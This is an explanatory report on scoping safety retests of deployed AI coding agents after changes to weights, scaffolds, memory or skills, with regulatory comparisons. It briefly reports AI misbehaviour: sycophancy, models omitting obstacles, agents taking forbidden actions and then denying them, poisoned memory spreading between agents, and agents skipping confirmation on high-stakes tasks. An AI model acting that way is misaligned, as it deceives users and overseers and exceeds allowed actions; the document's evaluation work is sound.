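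Suppose the coding agent retrieves a certain note in 10% of tasks and, independently, loads a certain skill in 5%. Both are active in 0.5% of tasks. In an assessment with 160 tasks, there is about a 45% chance that they are never active together. The company would need about 600 tasks for a 95% chance of activating the pair at least once. If the pair leads to a violation only one time in five, the company would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a violation.

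If the company writes tasks that call for both the note and the skill, it would need only 14 runs for the same 95% chance. It should therefore record which notes, skills and tools are active in each test and count the combinations it has tested. It can then write tasks for the untested combinations that could do the most harm.

The tests also have to measure the behaviour that changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers test many adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model before release. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data.

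OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The combined model did well in the standard evaluations and in a small user trial. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It had already tested the changes together, so more tests of the same kind would probably not have helped.

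### Approved changes that build up

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, studied agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, decides whether to keep each rule. Where possible, it replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases (sessions where the agent did well on at least one measure). It keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measure falls by that much in any replayed session.

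Over 16 runs with four models, the program accepted 420 rules after replay and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 did not improve the failure that had prompted them. The other 211 did, but they made a protected case worse, and all of them would have passed a test of the intended repair alone. So about a third of the rules that improved their target also did measurable damage elsewhere. The true share could be higher, because two protected cases cover little of what an agent does, or lower, because chance can move a replayed score by 0.05.

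A different problem appeared as approved rules built up, even though each rule had passed its own test. On AppWorld, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna was ahead of an unmodified copy by an average of 0.017 over the first quarter of the tasks but behind by 0.016 over the last quarter. Between those quarters, the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, and the text the agent read per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the unmodified copy read. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or competed for the model's attention as the collection grew, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

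This decline may be due to chance. The researchers had figures over time for five combinations of model and test, and performance relative to the unmodified copy trended upward in three of them. Even if there were no real trends, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the five would show a trend this strong.

To guard against accumulated damage, the system replayed all the stored cases with all active rules in place, but this check did not detect the decline. It covered only sessions stored after an earlier failure, and it looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, while this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. The agent may also retrieve different rules in a replay than it would in live use. The decline became visible only because an unmodified copy attempted the same tasks in the same order. The company could similarly keep the April configuration and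 regularly run it alongside the current agent on a sample of new tasks.

Separately measured improvements may not add up either. In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) improved five parts of a scaffold independently. On 89 command-line tasks, each new part alone raised success by 1.9 to 3.0 points, and these gains sum to 11.6 points. The combined scaffold gained only 4.9 points, even after an extra round of editing to remove duplicated functions and conflicts. Chance could explain gains of two or three points on so few tasks, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

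### Signs that call for a whole-system retest

A change that affects nearly every task usually justifies a full retest. New weights, a rewritten system prompt, an automatic rewrite of the whole memory and a new method of retrieving notes all interact with whatever else the agent is using, so the company cannot limit the tests to a small set of combinations.

Small changes can also call for a full retest if together they make a dangerous action possible. One update may add a person whom the agent obeys, and another may add data, a tool or a password. The company should list all the people, information, tools and permissions added since the last full assessment, then ask what an agent with all of them could do. This would have exposed the problem with Bob's account before any test.

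Attribution results can suggest that changes interact. One sign is that the removal effects add up to much more or much less than the total change. Another is that a violation disappears when the company undoes either of two changes, in which case other combinations involving those changes may also be unsafe.

Many small updates may together make the agent very different from the assessed configuration, even if no single update was important. The time limit on carrying results over guards against this, but the company should retest sooner if the current agent's results on the shared sample move away from the April configuration's. For a dangerous capability, the main concern is an unexpected rise.

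Several similar reports that the tests can't explain are also a reason to look at the whole system, since checking one component at a time may find nothing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that its evaluations missed, and users complained about Claude Code before Anthropic could reproduce the faults.

Logs may also show the agent using notes, skills and tools together in ways that no test has covered. The company should then write tasks for the new combinations before it starts the full retest. If it only reruns the April tasks, the agent may pass again without ever using those parts together.

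## Retesting other instances that share the changed part

Fully retesting one customer's agent leaves the other 199 instances untested, even though many of them run the same weights or scaffold.

### How far a finding reaches

A finding about weights or a scaffold release applies to every instance that has loaded that version, while a finding about private memory normally applies to a single instance. If two parts produced the gain together, the company should look for instances that have both.

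Private memory can spread when someone copies notes or skills to another agent, or when a scheduled process moves them into a shared store. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which a poisoned private memory entered a shared one and influenced an agent that had never encountered the attack. In another attack, an agent imitated a malicious skill when writing a new one, which then became a template for later skills. Deleting the original would leave those later skills in place. A habit that one customer's agent picked up could also reach everyone through the weights when a developer trains on records of live use, as Cursor does.

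Gong and colleagues recommend recording these routes in a graph. Each node is one version of a part, and each link shows how a later version came from an earlier one, such as by copying, merging or training. The company can start at the suspect part and follow the links to everything derived from it. The graph shows only possible routes, so the company still has to test whether a later version has the same problem. Two instances with the same fault may also have acquired it separately.

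To use such a graph, the company needs an inventory of its instances:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version and adapters | Finding every instance with the same weights |
| Scaffold release, customer settings and added tools | Separating instances that only share a product name |
| Memory stores that the agent reads and writes, and the origin of copied notes | Tracing lessons from one agent to another |
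| Safeguards and human approvals | Showing which refusal results apply |
| Limits on steps, tokens and time | Explaining differences in success |
| Permissions and connected systems | Estimating the damage a failure could do |
| Test status | Showing which instances still need a test |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a similar list, the Harness Card, for published test results. An empty field in the last row could mean that nobody has tested the instance, that nobody can test it, or that a test found it unaffected. Gong and colleagues advise distinguishing these cases.

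### Does the same part have the same effect elsewhere?

New weights might raise the success rate by 20 points in one scaffold and 5 in another. Public leaderboards for coding agents give some idea of how common such differences are, because they include the same models in different scaffolds.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed these results with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of exam questions. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For each attempt, the log-odds of success are:

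model + scaffold + pairing − difficulty of the task

The pairing term is whatever the separate model and scaffold terms leave unexplained. Across 166 runs on the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, models account for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairings for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data often can't separate a good model from a good scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlap. In those runs, the model accounts for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%.

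With so few runs, the intervals are wide: 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pairing. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work with much more overlap, gives a similar split, with 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pairing.

On this evidence, a large gain from new weights will probably appear in most scaffolds, but the pairing of model and scaffold can still matter in individual cases. In the overlapping SWE-bench runs, the effect of the pairing has a standard deviation of about 0.56 on the log-odds scale. If an average pairing solves a task half of the time, one that is a standard deviation better solves it 64% of the time. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of tasks in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

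Some of the pairing term is noise or unrecorded differences. Runs with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error can explain, probably in part because the names covered different versions or attempt limits. The inventory therefore needs exact version numbers.

Bulut also predicted scores for combinations of a model and a scaffold that appeared separately in the data but never together. The average error was 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Predictions this accurate can help the company decide which instances to test first, but the company can't use them to clear an instance whose predicted score is a few points below the level at which it restricts access.

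### Why studies disagree about scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They collected published cases with large gaps between scaffolds. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a different coding test in one scaffold and 34% in another.

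They also ran three models in three scaffolds, attempting 100 software faults twice in each combination:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.1** | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance in these nine scores and the model for 3%, with the rest due to the pairing of model and scaffold and to noise. The models also rank differently under different scaffolds, although half of the reversals the researchers count depend on a lead of one attempt in 200.

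Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that the choice of scaffold made almost no difference for two of three models. They ran each model on 642 repaired coding tasks in three scaffolds. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and scaffolds, because a component's share of variance depends on which systems a study includes. Bulut's data cover almost three years of submissions, so the models differ greatly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, and their minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. A company that replaces a model with a slightly better version is closer to the second study, so the scaffold may explain more of the differences among its instances than Bulut's 14% suggests.

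The published gaps also have several causes, because different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets. The researchers collected these cases to support an argument, so typical gaps are probably smaller.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of Dan and colleagues' tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in each scaffold and Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, while Inkling solved 21 to 32. Stronger models may depend less on their scaffold, but even the hardest tasks were fairly easy for them. Kimi K3 also used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

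Some scaffolds mainly affect whether the agent finishes. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. The model explained 58% of the variance, the scaffold 12%, their interaction 12% and differences between repeated runs 18%. For two kinds of task, the paper also compared scores on the questions that the agent answered in every scaffold. In eight of ten comparisons, those scores differed by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. Scaffold effects may therefore be larger when tasks are long or time limits are tight.

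A scaffold can also hide differences between models by handling the important decisions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that download records from an unreliable source. Seven models produced identical data when the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, but their scores ranged from 0 to 1 when they had to do this work themselves. If the company tested new weights in a scaffold that does this work, it would see no change and might wrongly clear customers whose scaffold leaves the work to the model.

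The pairing accounts for a modest share in all these studies. Even in Dan and colleagues' data, it makes up only about 11% of the variance that model, scaffold and pairing explain together. So a large effect will usually have the same direction in other instances, but its size is less certain. The effects of small scaffold parts are less predictable. When Wang and colleagues removed a planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks fell by 18 points, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's did not change.

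### Safety findings in other instances

A safety finding may not carry over to another instance even when the capability does. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports how well four models followed the rules of a simulated bank in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 1.9 percentage points for one model and 11.5 for another. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models in compliance when another copy of itself reviewed each action (93.6%), and last when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The test for whether scaffold effects differ between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

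*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for harmful requests. Some scientific scaffolds made a model comply more often, while others made little difference or made it comply less often.

In Huyut's experiment, the models often miscounted days when deciding whether a customer could still withdraw from a loan, and they handled only 67% to 71% of those cases correctly in each scaffold. The reviewer did not help, probably because it made the same mistake. A limitation of the model is likely to affect every instance that runs it, whereas a failure caused by missing information may affect only some scaffolds.

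Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, show why the inventory should list safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

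If a test shows that Mythos has become better at hacking, the result matters for Fable too, because users who get around Fable's safeguards could use the same ability. A low hacking score on Fable would be poor evidence about Mythos, since the safeguards may have blocked attacks the model could have completed. A company with two versions like these should measure the capability on the one with fewer safeguards and measure refusals on each.

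A fault can also be less visible in the developer's own scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A customer who runs the model in another scaffold may not have those instructions.

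A company that tested GPT-6.2 Astra only in Codex could therefore underestimate the problem elsewhere. It should also run the tests without the added instructions, then search its inventory for instances that use the model without similar instructions. Adding the instructions to those instances' scaffolds is a sensible first fix, but they may work less well alongside a different prompt, so the company needs to test the result.

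### Moving memory and skills to another agent

Skills that one model has learned usually help other models. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports 18 transfers among three models, all of which improved on using no skills by 2.85 to 50 points, though skills developed for the receiving model always worked better. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) reports gains in 11 of 12 transfers between two models, and in all 12 transfers between Claude Code and Codex, with average gains of three to four points. In *SwarmBench* (2026), experience from GPT-5.4 helped four other models in 14 of 16 settings. If one customer's notes make an agent better at hacking, the company should expect them to help other agents that receive them, including agents on a different model.

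There are exceptions, and some are large. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, moved skills among models on five kinds of task. By a count of their published scores, 49 of 56 transfers beat having no skills. The two biggest losses both came from spreadsheet skills that the smallest model had written. These are some of the success rates on spreadsheet tasks, with the model using the skills at the top:

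| Skills written by | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No skills** | 14.6% | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| **Qwen-3.5-4B** | 21.1% | 40.6% | 18.1% |
| **Qwen-3.6-27B** | 33.0% | 81.7% | 63.4% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash** | 23.0% | 76.0% | 76.6% |

The smallest model's skills contained workarounds, such as writing commands on a single line. These helped that model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skills also required extra checks, which could use up Gemini's allowed steps before it finished.

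A skill can also help another model even when it doesn't help the model that wrote it. On questions about long documents, Qwen-3.5-4B's skills lowered its own success rate from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The larger model was better at following the detailed search instructions. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar result on robot tasks, where one model succeeded 46.9% of the time without skills, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's.

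Even if ablation shows that a customer's notes add nothing, the company can't assume that they are harmless to share. It should test shared notes with the strongest model that can read them.

Pooled experience needs its own test because it may be more useful than anything a single agent has learned. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills drawn from several models' experience, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills drawn from one model's. But skills made for one job lowered performance in another by 4.8 to 7.5 points, so results for one group of users may not apply to another.

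How the scaffold selects and presents the experience also matters. On GAIA, a set of general research questions, the method in *XferAgent* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 3.99 points. Every competing memory method in that comparison made the model less accurate than it was with no memory.

These experiments measured useful work, and unsafe habits may transfer differently. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that remembered a request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up and later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. Such a memory might do little damage in an agent that can only edit test files. But if it reached a shared store, an agent with access to customer records could act on it.

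### Choosing which instances to test

The company rarely needs to test all 200 instances. It can group those that are likely to behave alike and choose a few from each group:

1. List every instance that has the suspect part. If the finding depends on two parts together, give priority to instances with both.

2. Group the instances by exact model version, scaffold release, shared memory and safeguards. For example, 120 instances might run the current scaffold with only private memory, 50 might also use an organisation's shared store, and 30 might run an older scaffold. Private notes differ too much to define groups, so treat them as variation within a group.

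3. In each group, test the instance where a failure would do the most damage, usually because it has wide permissions or valuable systems to attack. Also test the most unusual one, such as an instance with very long notes or tools that the customer built. Add two at random, because the company may be wrong about what makes an instance unusual.

4. Repeat the tests that produced the original finding, along with the fixed safety tests. Run them on copies of the agents' memories. If a customer doesn't allow a copy, record that instance as untestable and do not assume that it is safe.

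5. If the instances in a group disagree, find out how they differ, split the group along that difference and test more instances on each side. If whole groups disagree, stop carrying results from one to another.

Choosing some instances deliberately matters because random samples easily miss small clusters. If ten of the other 199 instances had received a dangerous set of notes, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about a third of the time. Searching the inventory for copied notes could find them directly.

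The company also has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as disagreement. If two equally capable agents each attempt the 40 exercises once, their success rates can differ by as much as 22 percentage points by chance, using the usual 95% range. Five attempts at each exercise reduce this to about 10 points. With many comparisons, a few will exceed the limit by chance, so the company should repeat any that do before it widens the test. However, one confirmed severe failure is enough reason to widen it.

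Testing four instances from each of the three groups above, with five attempts at each of 40 exercises, takes 2,400 runs. At the earlier price per task, that costs about $1,100 to $9,900. The sample should be larger when many instances share the part, because a missed problem would do more damage.

Bulut's results suggest that if the company knows how difficult each exercise is, it can reduce the number of runs by choosing each new exercise to match its current estimate of the agent's ability. On SWE-bench, 25 exercises chosen this way predicted the score on all 500 to within 3.2 points on average, compared with 7 points for the plain success rate on 25 random exercises. These difficulty ratings require many earlier runs, which a company with 40 private hacking exercises may not have. A short test of overall ability can also miss one dangerous new skill, so the company should always include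 the exercises that the agent newly solved in November.

Ordinary conversation logs are a poor substitute for these tests. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer it had not. When the company screens untested instances, it should read the record of their actions.

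## What current rules require after a partial change

Even if a narrow retest is enough on technical grounds, a law or a developer's own published policy may require more. The most relevant rules are the European Union's code for advanced AI models, US guidance on medical devices that contain AI, and the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves. The EU code would apply to the company in the example only if it supplies one of the most advanced models. The medical guidance has the most detailed procedure for a product that keeps changing, although it would not apply to a coding agent.

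### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026.

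Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the Code carries out a full risk assessment and gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The provider must update both if it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation "has been materially undermined". One example in the Code is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, which might come from more training, new tools or extra computing power while the model runs. Other examples are a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the earlier tests were misleading.

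Changes to the scaffold can reopen an assessment even if the weights stay the same. Under the Code, providers should also consider the design of the whole system, any software that developers may build around the model, and how much computing power the model will have in use. Their tests must match the expected conditions of use, for example by using equivalent scaffolding and tools.

The Code does not mention an agent's stored notes, but its examples are not a complete list. If seven months of notes made an agent much better at hacking, that would probably count as a material change in capability or in the system around the model. The Code gives no figure for how large a change must be to count as material.

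The deadline for reassessing a model depends on whether the provider changed it deliberately. If a provider deliberately changes a model enough to require a new report, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. If the change comes from notes that build up during use, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment after it learns of the problem. The stronger agent could stay in use in the meantime, unless the provider finds the risk unacceptable and has to restrict or withdraw the model.

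The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In those four weeks, a model on Cursor's five-hour cycle could be updated more than 130 times. This cycle is compatible with the Code only because most updates are too small to count as material. The provider needs to compare the current model with the one in its last report, because comparing each update only with the previous one could miss a large change made in small steps.

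Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, but a provider that tests only with an empty memory could wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. The Code requires lighter tests at trigger points that the provider chooses, which can include fixed dates. A monthly test on a copy of an agent with a long memory would fit this rule and could reveal gains that did not come from a new release.

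### Reusing earlier results under the Code

A provider repeating a full assessment can carry over results from parts of the earlier one that are "still appropriate", but has to be able to explain why each result still holds. The Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, much like the "out of date if" entry in the record described earlier.

The Code also reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code's publication. The provider must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

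1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.

2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous capability. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

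The coding agent's rise from 12 to 20 of 40 hacking exercises would make the second condition hard to meet. This 20-point rise might be chance, since by the earlier estimate two equally capable agents could differ by as much as 22 percentage points on a single run of 40 exercises. But the Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, so this uncertainty is a reason not to treat the two versions as equally safe.

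A provider applies these conditions to each risk separately. It might use them for biological weapons, where nothing has changed, while doing a full assessment of hacking. For a risk that qualifies, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators. If every identified risk qualifies, it can also skip the six-monthly report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it left out. Component attribution would narrow an assessment by part of the system instead of by type of risk.

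The Code also treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model, and directs providers to focus their assessments on the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A provider with hundreds of instances therefore can't rely on a test of its most heavily protected version.

### How a developer might apply the Code

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has turned these rules into a template that developers can adapt, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template is written for an imaginary developer, and METR does not present it as an ideal policy or guarantee that it fully satisfies the Code.

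In the template, the developer runs light tests at set points during development, such as at each doubling of effective compute (a measure of training that also counts improvements in method), after each round of further training, and before the model gets new tools. It runs a full assessment after any material change in the model's capabilities, behaviour, configuration or access to resources.

For the coding agent, new weights and new tools would each trigger a light test, but growing memory would not. The template also calls for a test when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks, but this would catch capabilities gained from memory only if someone ran the benchmarks on the agent with its accumulated notes. The information developers should give evaluators does cover memory, including any use of "online learning, or scratchpad shared between many instances". That would help evaluators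 test the system in its current state, but a shared store can keep growing after they finish.

If the new model is similarly safe or safer on a given risk, the template allows lighter tests to confirm that the model remains within known limits. The developer still runs full assessments for the other risks. When updating a report, the developer can refer to unchanged sections of the old one instead of republishing them.

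### Planned changes to medical devices

US manufacturers of medical devices normally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can instead approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for a device that uses AI should contain. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA approves it.

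Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-ray images. The manufacturer wants to retrain the AI model each year and later have it accept images from a second make of scanner. Its plan would have three parts.

The description of modifications lists each change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also state how often the manufacturer expects to make updates and whether software will apply them automatically. If hospitals will receive different versions, the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify the difference.

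The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The manufacturer sets the passing criteria beforehand and keeps its test data separate from its training data. If a change fails a test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.

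In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each include only one change, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the planned tests will keep the device safe. The manufacturer must also discuss how the changes affect one another and what they do together. In the terms used earlier, the assessment covers the effect of adding each part, the interactions between parts and the combined effect.

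This analysis does not replace tests of the entire device. Where applicable, the protocol should include those tests after each change and with the planned changes combined. The manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original device and the previous version. If ten updates each lower accuracy by half a percentage point, each might pass a comparison with the previous version, but a comparison with the original would show a loss of five points.

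In their joint statement *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), FDA, Health Canada, and MHRA ask manufacturers to check that individual and cumulative changes remain appropriate over time. They also recommend having a way to stop or reverse a change that fails its performance criteria.

The FDA allows manufacturers to reuse some earlier work. A manufacturer may test a planned change with a subset of the original tests if it describes and justifies the difference. In a new application, it can refer to earlier applications for anything that has not changed. The FDA intends to focus on the aspects that have changed most and does not plan to reassess the adequacy of changes made under an approved plan.

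An approved change plan comes closest to official approval of a narrow retest, but the manufacturer has to get the plan approved before making the change. Attribution results from past updates could help justify a smaller set of tests in the next plan, but they could not excuse departing from the current one. An unplanned significant change will probably need a new application, and departing from an approved plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

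The guidance covers devices that keep learning automatically and suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can change. An agent that writes free-text notes several times a day would still be hard to fit into a plan, because nobody can list the notes in advance. The manufacturer might have to restrict the agent to a few kinds of information and test the device at the limits of what it could store.

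### Developers' own frameworks

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report, with its risk assessment and test results, for releases of its most advanced models. This applies to new models and to existing models released with significant changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities. Meta's examples of such changes include new tools, scaffolding and workflows, so a release can require a new report even if the weights are the same.

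This trigger depends on a release, but an agent's memory can grow without one. Meta also promises to update a report when changed circumstances materially alter the earlier risk assessment, which could cover gains from memory. But someone has to discover the gain first. Meta's two examples of changed circumstances are a major incident and a deployment that gives the model more access or freedom than before.

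Meta presumes that a model keeps its original risk rating after "non-material" fine-tuning, scaffolding or tool integration, even if the change somewhat increases a dangerous capability. The modified model must also keep at least equivalent safeguards. The rule does not specify how to treat a long series of small increases. A company that copied it would need to add up the changes since the last full assessment, or the agent could become much more capable while keeping its old rating.

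Meta partly guards against later improvements by testing models with the tools and scaffolding available for the planned use, and by trying to draw out their best performance. In its first hacking test, Meta gives the model ten attempts at each simple exercise and counts the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category is rated "moderate or lower" for hacking risk.

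The coding agent's April score of 12 out of 40 can't be compared with Meta's threshold because it comes from one attempt at each exercise. Ten attempts at each would still give 30% if the agent can solve only those 12 exercises, but about 97% if it has an independent 30% chance on every attempt. A company that wants to use the threshold therefore has to repeat the test, even if the agent hasn't changed.

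OpenAI bases its assessments on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian law and the EU Code, so the Code's grounds for reassessment are also relevant to its models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests on Astra, an upcoming model, it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. If notes in one customer's agent caused a similar gain in capability, tests of a new model would not reveal it.

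Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 2.1 in March 2025 to version 3.4 in July 2026, and now has a chapter on the scope, timing and external review of Risk Reports. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model should check the current policy and ask whether the developer's tests include long-term memory. The developer may never see notes that the agent keeps on a customer's machine, so the company may have to test for itself whether those notes make the agent more capable.

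### Whether attribution can justify a narrower retest

The main differences are:

| | What reopens the assessment | Memory and scaffold | Use of earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A material change in capability, behaviour or use, with six-monthly updates for top models | Tools and integration count; memory probably does | Allowed if still appropriate |
| METR | Any material change, with light tests at set points | New tools require a light test; evaluators should know about shared memory | Lighter tests for risks that have not grown |
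| FDA | A significant change outside the approved plan | Tests cover the whole device, including automatic updates | A subset of the original tests, if justified in advance |
| Meta | A release with materially greater dangerous capability, or changed circumstances | Tools and scaffolding count; memory could | Smaller changes keep the old risk rating |

None of these provisions lists component attribution as grounds for a narrower retest, but a company could use it as supporting evidence. Under the EU Code, it could help show which earlier results are still appropriate. For example, if ablations trace a rise in hacking skill to one customer's private notes, results from agents without those notes may still hold. The rise would remain material whatever its source, and the provider would need separate evidence about refusals and unauthorised actions.

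Under a rule like Meta's, a company might use attribution to argue that a new scaffold is a non-material change. Whether that argument holds could depend on which effect the company measures. In the earlier invented example, adding the new scaffold to the assessed configuration raised the success rate by 8 points, but removing it from the current system lowered the rate by 20 points. If the scaffold is already running with the new memory and model, the company should use the second figure, which is much harder to call non-material.

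## Choosing the scope of a retest when the attribution is uncertain

Laws and published policies set a minimum for retesting. Above that minimum, the company has to choose a scope, often with an attribution it only partly trusts. It can do so by comparing the extra cost of a wider retest with the loss it would probably prevent.

### Comparing two retests

Let p be the chance that a change has created a problem, such as a new hacking skill or a fall in refusals. The wider retest is worth running when:

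p × (extra share of problems it detects) × (loss from a missed problem) > extra cost

In an earlier illustration, a full retest was worth running if it had more than a 0.25% chance of catching a problem the narrow test would miss. That chance is the product of the first two terms here. Separating them helps because an attribution mainly affects p, while the share of problems detected depends on the tests.

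In another invented example, a narrow retest costs 20 units and detects 60% of problems, a whole-system retest costs 120 units and detects 90%, and a missed problem costs 5,000 units. The wider test costs 100 units more and detects an extra 30% of problems. If p is the probability that there is a problem, the wider test is worth the extra cost when p × 0.30 × 5,000 is more than 100, or when p is above about 6.7%.

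Suppose ablations point to memory, and the company puts p at 3% if memory doesn't interact with the scaffold. The interval for that interaction is wide, however, and includes effects large enough to matter. The company judges that there is an even chance of such an interaction and that it would raise p to 21%. Averaging the two cases gives a p of 12%, which changes the decision:

| | Narrow retest | Whole-system retest |
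|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | 20 | 120 |
| Expected loss from misses if p is 3% | 60 | 15 |
| **Total if p is 3%** | 80 | 135 |
| Expected loss from misses if p is 12% | 240 | 60 |
| **Total if p is 12%** | 260 | 180 |

The company doesn't need to know the chance of an interaction precisely, because the wider test is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 20%. It could also run more ablations before choosing. If they ruled out an interaction, the company would save 55 units by testing narrowly. That result has a 50% chance, so the extra ablations are worth at most 27.5 units, not much more than a narrow retest costs.

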